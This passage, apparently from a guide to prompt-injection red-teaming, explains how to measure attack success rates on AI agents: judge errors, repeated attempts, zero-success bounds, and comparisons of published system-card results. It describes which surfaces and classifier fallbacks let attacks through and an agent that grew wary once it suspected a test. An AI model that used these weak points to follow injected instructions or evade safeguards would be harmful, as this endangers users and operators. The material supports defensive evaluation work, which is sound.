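The correction becomes unstable when the true positive rate is close to the false positive rate, meaning the judge can barely distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. The formula then divides by a number near zero, so small errors in the inputs become large errors in the result. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the method assumes the true positive rate is the higher of the two.

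The other is when the measured rate is close to the false positive rate, as in the example. If the judge's real false positive rate were 1.5% instead of 2%, the corrected answer would be 1.1% instead of 0.5%. If it were 2.5%, the answer would be slightly below zero, which is impossible. An error in the true positive rate matters far less here. Using 80% instead of 90% raises the answer only from 0.5% to 0.56%.

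Testers must estimate both rates from runs that people have labelled, and a small sample makes those estimates uncertain. Suppose testers have 100 labelled successes and 100 labelled failures, which give exactly the rates in the example. With 24 flags in 1,000 attempts, Lee and colleagues' method would give a 95% confidence interval for the attack success rate of zero to about 3.3%. Labelling 1,000 failures instead of 100 would lower the upper limit only to about 2.1%.

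Reusing error rates from a test of another model is also risky. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models' answers to exam questions using the same judge error rates for both, and in one case the corrected result confidently favoured the wrong model. Zhang and colleagues point out that the formula can't recover the true rate when a judge flags nothing, which is what happened in the ordering agent's 100 conversations.

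When successes are rare, reading the flagged runs is better than relying on the formula. Reading 24 transcripts takes a few hours and would identify the four or five real successes. Finding successes that weren't flagged is harder, because a random sample of the other 976 runs would probably contain none. Testers could instead look at unflagged runs in which the assistant did something unusual, such as opening an account unrelated to the ticket.

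### Control runs without the attack

A control run repeats the same task with the injection removed. If the assistant emails B's record to the wrong person even when the ticket is harmless, the fault is serious, but the attack did not cause it. If the judge flags a control run in which nothing went wrong, the flag is a false positive.

Unless testers also send the requests without a jailbreak, they can credit the jailbreak with answers the model would have given anyway. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a large comparison of jailbreaks that used 160 supposedly harmful requests. Even without a jailbreak, the requests were counted as successful attacks 31% of the time on one model and 52% on another. Some of the requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps.

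Nguyen and colleagues included 720 runs without an attack in their benchmark, which let them compare each model's ordinary performance with its performance under attack. For the support assistant, testers could send each ticket in two versions, one with the injection and one with a harmless paragraph of similar length. If the assistant fails equally often on both, the ticket's length or format may be the cause.

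Control runs can underestimate the judge's false positive rate, because their transcripts contain no suspicious text. One remedy is to paste the injection into the ticket text in a clean run's transcript and send the edited transcript to the judge. The assistant ran without the injection, so any flag for following it is a false positive.

### Usefulness and wrongful blocking

An agent that refuses every request passes every attack test. Testers therefore also need to report, at a minimum, how many ordinary tasks the application completes and how often its defences block harmless input.

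Nasr and colleagues measured task completion alongside attack success on AgentDojo. These are their results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, alone and with four of the detectors they tested:

| Detector | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of the adaptive search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 100% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 94% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 90% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 90% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 71% |

PIGuard gave the most protection, but with it the agent completed only about half as many tasks as it did with no detector. Protect AI reduced task completion just as much and blocked far fewer attacks. In some scenarios, it misclassified the secret the attacker wanted as an attack and removed it, which made the attacker's goal impossible. The evaluation excluded those scenarios. A tester who kept them would have credited the detector with stopping theft when it had removed data the agent was supposed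 to use.

Testers should also measure usefulness during an attack. If a ticket with an injection makes the assistant stop work on the whole queue, the attacker has failed to steal B's record but has found an easy way to disrupt support. Nguyen and colleagues score task completion both with and without attacks for this reason. They also found that adding security instructions to the prompt cut attack success from 58.2% to 14.3% on a set of particularly vulnerable cases, but the effect on task completion varied between models. An operator can't assume that a defence that barely reduced task completion at another company will have the same effect with its own model.

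To measure wrongful blocking, testers can run several hundred real past tickets through a test copy after replacing the personal details. The sample should include harmless tickets that resemble attacks, such as one from a customer who pastes in a suspicious email to ask whether it is real, or one who writes "ignore my previous message". If the company receives 2,000 tickets a day and the detector wrongly blocks 1% of them, 20 customers a day will go unanswered until somebody notices.

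## Attempts, rates and the meaning of zero successes

After the judge has ruled on every run, somebody has to turn the verdicts into a rate, and one set of verdicts can give several. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, for example, describes a month-long contest in which almost 2,000 people attacked agents running on 22 models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) gives enough figures for three success rates:

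- About 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or 3.4%.
- Measured against user sessions, which could contain several attempts, the rate was 12.7%.
- Every model eventually failed on every target behaviour, so the rate per behaviour was 100%.

All three are correct, but they measure different things. The success rate per attempt is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. The success rate within k attempts, where k is the attempt budget, is the share of scenarios in which at least one of the k attempts works.

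Suppose testers try 60 scenarios on the support assistant ten times each and get 12 successes in 600 runs. The rate per attempt is 2%. The rate within ten attempts, meaning the share of scenarios that succeeded at least once, is 5% if all 12 successes came from three scenarios and 20% if each came from a different scenario.

The success rate per attempt suits an attacker who sends one message to each of many companies. If the attacker is a customer who can open a new ticket whenever the last one fails, a better measure is the rate of success within k attempts, where k is the number of tickets the company would let through before somebody noticed.

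### From one attempt to many

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. Two independent attempts both fail with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Success rate per attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 100 | Within 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
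| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Almost 100% |

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that attempts don't affect one another. Both assumptions can fail in a real test. If a detector always blocks a certain sentence, sending it 100 times provides no more evidence than sending it once. An attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the fiftieth try than on the first.

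### The curve for Claude Opus 4.5

Test results for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025 and has since replaced, show how far the formula can be off. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model reports attacks by Gray Swan with limits of 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Gray Swan used attacks from the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark that had worked on several models. It had built the benchmark from successful attacks in the contest with 1.8 million attempts.

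Anthropic published the results as a chart, and Willison (2025) listed its values in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time at one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63.0% within 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100.

The gap can arise when scenarios differ in difficulty. For example, if each attempt has a 50% chance of success in one of ten scenarios and no chance in the other nine, the average success rate per attempt is 5%. From that average, the formula predicts that about 40% of scenarios will be broken within ten attempts. The actual figure is about 10%, because only the one weak scenario can be broken, and ten attempts are almost certain to break it.

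The average also understates the risk in the weak scenario. An attacker who knows which scenario is weak will succeed within ten tries 99.9% of the time, so testers should publish results for each scenario as well as the average.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful requests. For each individual request, the chance that every attempt had failed fell about as fast as the formula predicts. The average of that chance over all requests fell much more slowly, because a few requests had such low success rates that even many attempts on them failed.

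The Opus 4.5 figures fit a simple split of this kind. If attacks succeed 7.5% of the time in 63% of scenarios and never in the rest, the results are 4.7%, 34% and 63%, very close to the published values. But split B in the table fits about as well, with an 8.4% success rate in 55% of scenarios and 0.2% in the other 45%.

| Attempts | Published | Formula with p = 4.7% | Split A: 37% of scenarios never break | Split B: every scenario can break |
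|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% | 33% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 63% | 63% |
| 1,000 | Not tested | Almost 100% | 63% | 94% |

The two splits give nearly the same results up to 100 attempts. At 1,000 attempts, more than a third of scenarios are still safe under split A and hardly any are under split B. The published figures aren't enough to tell which split is closer to the truth.

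### Predicting results for larger budgets

A tester who can run only 100 attempts per scenario may still want to know what would happen in 1,000. Applying the formula to the observed success rate in each scenario and averaging the results can underestimate the risk, because a scenario with no successes in 100 attempts gets a rate of zero and is treated as unbreakable however many attempts follow.

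Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested three kinds of jailbreak on two models, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B, with the same 159 harmful requests. The obvious method of predicting the success rate within 1,000 attempts from the results of 100 was wrong by 12 percentage points on average, and its predictions were almost always too low. In the worst case, it predicted 65% when the true rate was 88%.

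Their own method assumes that the success rates of different requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. It estimates the curve's shape from the number of successes on each request, then projects the share of requests that will remain unbroken:

unbroken share after N attempts ≈ unbroken share after n attempts × (n/N)^α.

The exponent α depends on how many requests have success rates close to zero. With this method the average error fell to 1.7 points.

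The result depends on the assumed curve. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of more elaborate jailbreaks, tried the method and found that a single Beta distribution could not describe its data, because the jailbreaks worked on nearly every attempt for some requests and rarely for a long tail of others. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes the shape of the long-run curve and argues that an apparent speed-up at large budgets comes from the limited size of the datasets.

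For Opus 4.5, a crude version of the projection, with α taken from the change between 10 and 100 attempts, gives 79% within 1,000 attempts, which is between the two splits' figures of 63% and 94%. An operator who needs to know the result at 1,000 attempts should make that many, at least in the scenarios with the worst consequences.

Going the other way is safer. If testers have run a scenario n times and seen c successes, they can estimate the success rate for any smaller budget k by asking how often a random selection of k of those runs would include a success. Feng and colleagues cite the formula from research on code-writing models:

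1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With two successes in 20 runs, the estimate for ten attempts is 76%. Putting the observed 10% into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives only 65%. The better estimate requires the runs to be independent, so it does not work for an adaptive attack in which later attempts build on earlier ones.

The number of attempts also affects which attack looks more dangerous. On GPT-4.1 mini, Feng and colleagues found that a model trained to write jailbreaks succeeded more often on the first attempt than random changes to letters and capitalization. By 15 attempts the random changes had the higher success rate, and within 1,000 they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the trained model. A company that chooses its attacks by their success at one attempt could therefore leave out the one that works best over many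 attempts.

### Zero successes in n attempts

If 300 independent attempts on the support assistant all fail, the success rate could be zero, or it could be low enough that none of the 300 happened to succeed.

To find the highest rate that is still plausible, testers can look for the value of p at which a clean result would be a 5% fluke:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−pn), so pn is about 3.0, the natural logarithm of 20. The upper bound at 95% confidence is therefore about

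3/n.

With no successes in 300 attempts, the upper bound on the true success rate is 1%, or 0.99% without the approximation. If the true rate were higher, a test of this size would find at least one success more than 95% of the time.

A success rate well below that bound is still useful to an attacker. At 0.1% per attempt, testers who made 300 attempts would see no successes about three times in four, and would then report a clean result. A customer who opened 20 tickets a day for 50 days would make 1,000 attempts and, if they were independent, would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

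Testers can use the same rule to plan how many runs they need. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, they need about 30 runs if the attack works one time in ten, and about 3,000 if it works one time in a thousand. At the five cents per run assumed earlier for the support assistant, 3,000 runs cost $150.

Showing that a patient attacker is unlikely to succeed takes far more attempts. For an attacker who tries 1,000 times to have at most a 5% chance of succeeding, the success rate per attempt must be below about 0.005%. To be confident that the rate is that low, the company would need to run more than 58,000 independent attempts without a success. For a serious harm, a hard limit that blocks the action is usually a better use of the money.

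The bootstrap, a common way to calculate a confidence interval, can give a misleading result when every attempt has failed. It draws many random samples from the observed results and measures how much the rate varies between them. If the results contain only failures, so does every sample, and the software reports an interval from 0% to 0%. *Depth, Not Breadth* notes this problem for its own results and gives an exact upper bound of 3.6% instead. That is the bound for 100 independent cases when the interval allows 2.5% for error on each side. The 3/n rule puts the whole 5% on one side, which gives 3% for the same data, so a report should state which convention it used.

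Each test in the study consisted of 10,000 attempts, 100 on each of 100 requests. With n = 10,000, the 3/n rule would have given a bound of 0.03%. The study's bound is over a hundred times higher because repeated attempts on one request are not independent evidence about other requests.

### Why repeated runs count for less

Testers rarely make 300 unrelated attempts. More typically, they run 60 scenarios five times each. An attack that fails on the first run of a scenario will probably fail on the next four, so those four runs add less information than four new scenarios would.

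Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several members of one household. They divide the sample size by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. A correlation of 0 means that knowing one result doesn't help to predict the others, and a correlation of 1 means that all runs of a scenario turn out the same.

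With five runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2. The 300 runs are equivalent to about 300/4.2 = 71 independent attempts. If none succeeded, the upper bound on the success rate is 3/71, or about 4.2%, instead of 1%.

Fewer scenarios with more repeats make this worse. The coverage record in the earlier example had 12 scenarios through PDF attachments, each run ten times. If the attack failed in all 120 runs, the simple rule would give a bound of 2.5%. At a correlation of 0.8, the runs are equivalent to fewer than 15 independent attempts, and the bound is about 19%.

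Testers can't estimate the correlation from a test in which no attack worked, because every run has the same result. They can estimate it from earlier rounds in which some attacks worked. Otherwise, they can assume the worst case and count each scenario once, which gives an upper bound of about 5% for the 60 scenarios.

Repeats are still necessary because a single run will usually miss an attack that works one time in ten. But repeats mainly improve the estimates for the scenarios already chosen, and testers need additional scenarios to learn more about the rest. With a fixed number of runs, a reasonable plan is to spread most of them across many scenarios and reserve long series of repeats for the harms that matter most.

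Anthropic's system card reports a result of zero successful attacks that should be interpreted the same way. Shade, Gray Swan's adaptive attack tool, got up to 200 attempts at each scenario in which Opus 4.5 operated a computer. With extended thinking, which lets the model reason longer before acting, Opus 4.5 resisted every attack, even without additional safeguards. Anthropic writes that the model "fully saturated this benchmark" and that the company plans stronger attacks.

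The system card does not give the number of scenarios, but the other percentages within 200 attempts (14.3%, 28.6%, 85.7% and 92.9%) are all multiples of one fourteenth. If there were 14 scenarios, zero broken scenarios is compatible with a true rate of up to 19%. The thousands of failed attempts are strong evidence about those 14 scenarios but only weak evidence about others.

Small numbers also explain an odd result in the same table. For an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the attack success rate within 200 attempts rose from 85.7% to 92.9% when Anthropic switched its safeguards on. The attack probably succeeded in 13 of 14 scenarios instead of 12, which is little evidence that the safeguards did harm.

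### 6,000 emails and no leak

A public experiment in 2026 recorded no successes in an unusually large number of attempts. In *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, Irarrázaval (2026) describes giving an agent an email address and inviting readers of a technology forum to make it reveal a file of secrets. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with about 15 lines of security instructions. In three days, 1,600 people sent it 4,000 emails, and the secrets never leaked. Willison (2026) reports that by June there had been 6,000 attempts, still without a leak.

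The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.05% for 6,000 attempts. Even at face value, that would allow an attacker with 1,000 tries a 39% chance of success. The real bound is higher because the emails were far from independent:

- Some people sent many similar messages. One sent 20 variations in four minutes.
- After a few hundred attacks, the agent began to skip emails that it took for more injections, so those attacks never got a full test.
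- Around the 500th email, the agent noted in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. Later emails therefore reached an agent that was expecting attacks.

The support assistant would have no such warning if it met one malicious ticket among hundreds of ordinary ones. A test that mixes attacks into normal work and resets the agent's memory between runs would match those conditions more closely.

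Irarrázaval adds that most of the attacks were single messages, and considers a patient attacker who exchanges 20 emails with the agent more dangerous than one who sends 20 variations at once. Testing with single messages does not measure that risk, however many are sent. The experiment is good evidence that casual attacks on a strong model with clear instructions mostly fail. Willison agrees that training has made injections much harder, but still would not deploy a system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage.

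### Attacks outside the sample

All the calculations so far treat the attempts as a random sample from some population of attacks, and the bound applies only to that population. If testers send 3,000 Base64 tickets and all of them fail, they can be confident that fewer than about one in a thousand such tickets would work, but they have learned almost nothing about a ticket disguised as a billing procedure in plain English.

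Running more static attacks doesn't show whether a defence can withstand adaptive ones. Spotlighting was one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke with an adaptive search. A million more static attacks on it would have produced a very precise estimate near 1% without revealing that weakness.

Real attackers don't choose at random either. They look for what works and keep using it, so the average success rate of a varied collection can be much lower than the rate they achieve. The average can also be higher than an attacker's rate. The attacks used on Opus 4.5 had already succeeded on other models, so the 4.7% success rate is a poor guide to how often an untrained customer would succeed on a first attempt. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* rightly describes that figure as the result of one "very strong" attack.

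The success rate depends heavily on how the attempts are selected. In the original contest, 3.4% of all attempts succeeded. When *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* replayed a selection of the successful ones on 19 models, one attempt per target behaviour succeeded for between 20% and 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model.

Success rates also depend on the type of application. VentureBeat reports that, within 200 attempts, attacks on Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a coding environment but succeeded 78.6% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards. If attacks through the support assistant's ticket text all failed, that would similarly be poor evidence about the security of a new feature that lets it browse customers' websites.

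Testers can't calculate how much an untried kind of attack would change the result, but they can add new kinds of attack when the result stays at zero. If adaptive attacks by a strong model, attacks by experienced people and replays of previously successful attacks all fail, the result is much more convincing than if three times as many attempts of one kind had failed.

### When two rates are comparable

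Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare and each test measures its quantity accurately. A confidence interval can't establish either condition, because it accounts only for sampling error.

A published comparison of two jailbreaks on Llama 2 13B gave them unequal numbers of attempts. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which tunes a suffix token by token, succeeded on 31% of requests. Generation Exploitation, which varies the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words, succeeded on 89%. However, the first method got only one answer per request, at the end of its tuning, while the second got 392, from which a scoring model chose the most promising. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts, so the comparison can't show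 which method is better.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested the effect of repetition alone. They sent harmful requests to the smaller Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak, up to 50 times each, at a setting that made its answers very random. At least one answer counted as harmful for 83% of requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks had reached 88% on that model with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but repeated attempts may explain most of the jailbreak's apparent success. Testers who report a success rate within k attempts should therefore also send the plain request k times.

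Accurate measurement requires a judge that makes similar errors on both systems, and scenarios that represent the harms in question. A change in the mix of scenarios can also change the success rate, even if security stays the same. In the contest, indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%, for an overall rate of 12.7%. With equal numbers of each, the overall rate would have been about 16%. Attackers also improve during a test. The contest added OpenAI's o3 late, when participants had more experience, so the success rate of attacks against it may be inflated.

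Even for one model, the published rates vary enormously. These are for Opus 4.5:

| Test | What the rate counts | Attempts allowed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored attacks from the ART benchmark | Scenarios broken | 100 | 63.0% |
| Shade, coding, extended thinking | Scenarios broken | 200 | 10.0% |
| Shade, computer use, extended thinking | Scenarios broken | 200 | 0% |
| Browser extension without safeguards | Successes among the attacks the model encountered | 100 per environment | 8.0% |
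| Browser extension with the newest safeguards | Successes among the attacks the model encountered | 100 per environment | 1.4% |

The safeguards cut the rate from 8.0% to 1.4% in the last two rows, which Anthropic measured with the same method. The difference between 63.0% and 1.4% is not a proper measure of the safeguards' effect, although both figures come from tests that allowed 100 attempts.

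Rates also lose their context when people repeat them. VentureBeat attributes rates of 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0% to Shade's attacks in coding environments. According to the system card, those figures belong to the ART benchmark, and Shade's rates for coding were 0.3% at one attempt and 10.0% within 200. A company that relied on the article to choose a coding assistant would have overestimated the measured risk several times over.

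Comparing two releases of the support assistant is simpler, because the company controls both tests. The testers should use the same scenarios, attempt budget, judge and attacking tool, and should let an adaptive attacker start afresh on each release. Then they should look at the scenarios whose results changed.

Suppose attacks broke 9 of 60 scenarios before a repair and 4 of 60 afterwards. The drop from 15% to 7% could be due to chance. If six scenarios went from broken to safe and one went from safe to broken, a split at least that uneven would occur one time in eight even if the repair had done nothing. Testing more scenarios of the same kind would settle whether the repair helped.

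### Figures to report with every rate

Chouldechova and colleagues found that published studies often leave it unclear how they calculated their success rates, and that nobody can correct this later unless the testers kept detailed logs. For the 12 successes in 600 runs on the support assistant, a sufficient record might look like this:

| Figure or fact | Example |
|---|---|
| Successes and totals as counts | 12 of 600 attempts, in 3 of 60 scenarios |
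| Attempt budget | 10 attempts per scenario |
| Confidence interval and the unit behind it | 1% to 14% of scenarios, at 95% confidence, counting each scenario once |
| Results by scenario | 8, 3 and 1 successes in the three broken scenarios, none in the other 57 |
| Kind of attack | Adaptive, with the attacking model, its settings and the techniques it tried |
| What the attacker knew | The system prompt and tool definitions, but not the detector's scores |
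| Rule for success and the judge's errors | Customer B's planted details in an outgoing email, found by a script that raised no false flags in 100 control runs |
| System tested | Model version, system prompt, permissions and detector settings on the day of the test |
| Channels left out | Images, spreadsheets and responses from the payment provider |

If none of the 600 attempts had succeeded, the first row would read "0 of 600 attempts, in 0 of 60 scenarios". The third row would give an upper bound of about 5% on the share of scenarios in which attacks of the kind tested would succeed within ten attempts.

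## What a model developer's scores say about a deployed application

A company choosing a model for the support assistant will usually see the developer's test results before it has any of its own. Developers publish these results in a system card, a document released with a new model. Anthropic, for example, reports that no indirect injection worked on Claude Fable 5.1 in tool-use tasks within 15 attempts. The support assistant is a tool-use application, so the company might conclude that little is left to test.

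A model developer's scores come from tasks and attacks that were not designed for the deployed application. Anthropic's system cards include cases in which changing either the tasks or the attacks changed the success rate of attacks on a model by a factor of 30 or more.

### The Gray Swan benchmark

Gray Swan builds its Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark from successful attacks in public contests like the one Dziemian and colleagues describe. Gray Swan removes duplicates, keeps the attacks that transfer well from one model to another, and replays them against new models. The attacks aim to cause harm that is hard to undo, such as stealing private data or making an unwanted payment. UK AISI, CAISI and several model developers helped build the benchmark.

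In 2026, Anthropic replaced ART, the benchmark behind the 63.0% figure for Claude Opus 4.5, with another benchmark. Claude models had scored at or near the best possible ART score for several releases, so ART scores could no longer be used to distinguish between them. Scores from the two benchmarks don't form a single trend.

The table shows the share of cases in which an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. The figures come from the cards for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and Fable 5.1 (September 2026).

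| | July version | September version |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 28 scenarios, 1,130 attacks | 37 scenarios, 1,804 attacks |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Not yet released | 1.0% |
| Best model from another developer | 16.5% (Muse Spark) | 9.2% (Gemini 3.7 Flash) |

In July, a single attack attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. A single attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 attempts did against Opus 5.

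Opus 5's score more than doubled between July and September. Gray Swan had added scenarios and attacks, and Anthropic had begun to require outside testers to leave its blocking classifiers on. On the September version of the test, Opus 5's score was almost five times Fable 5.1's. A buyer who compared Opus 5's July score of 2.0% with Fable 5.1's September score of 1.0% would think the newer model was only twice as resistant.

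The 1.0% for Fable 5.1 rests on only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs, counted from the details Anthropic gives. By chance alone, the number of successes could easily have been two or nine. Most of the risk was in computer use, where the agent operates a graphical interface and the attack success rate was 4.1% within 15 attempts. The rate was 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tool use. The zero is encouraging for the support assistant, but it comes from few scenarios. Even if 20 of the 37 scenarios involved tool use, a result of zero broken scenarios would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 14% across other tasks of the same kind.

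Selecting attacks that transfer makes the test harder than a random sample of contest entries would be, but the attacks are still static. Anthropic acknowledges that models used in the contests tend to score worse because participants tailored attacks to them, and it now leaves those models out of its comparison. That is fairer, but it means the contestants never attacked any of the models compared, whereas attackers can target a model directly once it is on sale.

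### One model on several surfaces

Developers use "surface" to mean the environment an agent works in, such as a code editor or a web browser. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026 and since superseded, had one of the sharpest contrasts in attack success between surfaces. No attack worked in coding, but in a graphical interface a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time without safeguards, according to VentureBeat. With safeguards, attackers still succeeded 57.1% of the time within 200 attempts.

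The July card has a more recent example. These are success rates per attempt, with extended thinking on and without the safeguards against injection:

| Surface | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.56% | 0.45% |
| Graphical interface | 0.54% | 0.82% |
| Web browser | 3.70% | 29.7% |

A buyer could treat the models as equals on the first two surfaces, but in the browser, attacks succeeded against Mythos 5 eight times as often as against the other model. The surface may not explain the whole difference, because Gray Swan's adaptive tool, Shade, produced the attacks for the first two surfaces, while professional red-teamers wrote the browser attacks.

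Two tests of Fable 5.1 even disagree about which surface is weaker:

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Coding | Graphical interface |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | 0.3% | 4.1% |
| Shade, scenarios broken within 200 attempts | 31 of 40 | 2 of 14 |

A company would worry about computer use if it read only the first row, and about coding if it read only the second. Each row gives the result of one set of attacks on a surface, which does not show that the surface is safe.

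### Requests that go to an older model

The Shade result for coding comes from a fallback to an older model. Fable 5.1 has blocking classifiers that look for dangerous requests, including requests about cyberattacks. When the cyber classifier fires, Claude Opus 4.8 answers in place of Fable 5.1. The same fallback applies to customers.

In the Shade coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, and attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests it answered. Fable 5.1 itself answered 369 requests, and no attack on those succeeded. The published success rate of 9.26% therefore almost entirely measures Opus 4.8.

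The same change explains why Opus 5 seemed to get worse. The same kind of attack succeeded against it 0.56% of the time in July, when Anthropic tested without fallbacks, and 2.68% of the time in September, when 57% of its requests fell back to Opus 4.8. The rate for Claude Sonnet 5, whose requests never fell back, stayed at about 0.3%.

Falling back to the older model did no harm on the Gray Swan benchmark, where both models resisted almost every attack. A classifier that triggers this fallback to stop people from misusing Fable 5.1 makes the product easier to hijack only when attacks are good enough to beat the older model. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

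For the support assistant, testers should record which model produced each answer and include some tickets about passwords, malware or hacked accounts. If a ticket's contents can trigger the classifier, the attacker has some control over which model reads the ticket. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has more permissive safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, so an injection score for one could be wrong for the other.

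Scores can also be published under the wrong settings. In September, Anthropic disclosed that Gray Swan had mislabelled some earlier results. Runs of Claude 5 models marked "without thinking" had used thinking, because the default had changed. The July card listed a 0.39% success rate for attacks on Opus 5 in a graphical interface without thinking, but the corrected test gave 3.57%. Fallbacks are unlikely to explain the increase, since the rate with thinking on fell slightly over the same period. A company that had read the July card and turned thinking off to save money would have taken on about nine times the risk it expected.

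### A stronger attacker on the same 40 scenarios

Gray Swan also trained a stronger version of Shade for coding, with more training on more varied attacks. Both versions practised on the 40 scenarios in the test, and both had 200 attempts at each. Here are the results for Opus 5 with thinking on:

| Test | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|
| July, first attacker, no fallbacks | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
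| September, first attacker, with fallbacks | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| September, stronger attacker | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| September, stronger attacker, safeguards on | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |

The stronger attacker also reversed the ranking of Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. Against the first attacker, Opus 5 had the lower attack success rate, at 2.68% compared with 9.26% for Fable 5.1. Against the second, Fable 5.1 had the lower rate, at 56.87%. All the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came through the fallback, and none of the 2,826 requests that it answered itself led to a success. However, those requests were not a random sample, because the classifier had already removed the ones that looked most like hacking, which could include many of the best attacks.

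The safeguard in the last row of the table is a set of detectors, which Anthropic calls probes, that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. They stopped most of the stronger attacker's attempts on Opus 5, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario. The probes would help a great deal against an attacker who gets one try, but much less against one who can keep opening tickets.

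Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as a useful stress test, but not as typical of normal conditions. It argues that a real attacker doesn't know the target deployment and risks detection with every attempt. That is reasonable for a private coding tool with unusual instructions, but less reassuring for a helpdesk that an outsider could imitate, since they could then practise on the imitation, as GPT-Red did with the vending machine.

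For browser use, Anthropic tested the complete product by running attacks in Claude Cowork with auto mode, which combines the probes with a second classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in none of the 110 environments with the safeguards on, compared with 10 with them off. If each environment counts as one trial, the 3/n rule still allows a true success rate of up to 2.7%. Red-teamers had also developed the attacks against the older Claude Opus 4.7 rather than Fable 5.1.

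This is probably the most useful kind of result in the card, because it covers a product that people use. It applies to Cowork users, but a company that builds its own assistant on Fable 5.1 should ask whether the probes and the tool-call classifier come with the model. If they don't, the figures without safeguards are the relevant ones.

### Scores from other developers

Other developers score their models differently. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol a robustness score of 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection, which means that about one in 35 indirect attacks worked. How good that result is depends on the attacks used, since it would be good against GPT-Red at full strength but poor against a list of old prompts.

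Google DeepMind's figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash, mentioned earlier, was the share of scenarios in which the model withstood an adaptive attacker for 150 attempts. Anthropic mostly gives the chance that an attack succeeds within 1, 10 or 15 attempts from a stored collection. A buyer can't convert one of these measures into another without the underlying runs, and so can't use them to rank the three developers' models.

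Even a comparison between two releases from one developer needs care, because a test stops distinguishing between models once they saturate it. Wallace and colleagues say that OpenAI's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests. If a developer replaces a saturated benchmark with a harder one, the next system card may show a higher attack success rate even if the new model is more robust.

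A good prompt injection score is also weak evidence about other risks. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in its card. The same model refused malicious coding and computer-use requests less often than any other model in the comparison. The injection results are useful to an operator worried about attacks in strangers' tickets, but an operator worried about its own users would want the refusal results.

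### A security vendor's ranking

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* is a third-party benchmark, though PromptArmor sells AI security services and benefits when models look vulnerable. It takes office tasks from GDPval, a collection of professional work tasks, and inserts attacks modelled on ones PromptArmor's researchers have found in real products. An agent might have to analyse a bond portfolio and recommend a trading strategy while the attacker tries to steal data or install ransomware.

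As of November 2026, the leaderboard covered 22 models. Attacks succeeded in 2.4% of cases on Gemini 4 Carbon, 10.0% on Claude Fable 5.2 and 91.4% on Grok 4.5. The average over the first 21 models was 34.9%.

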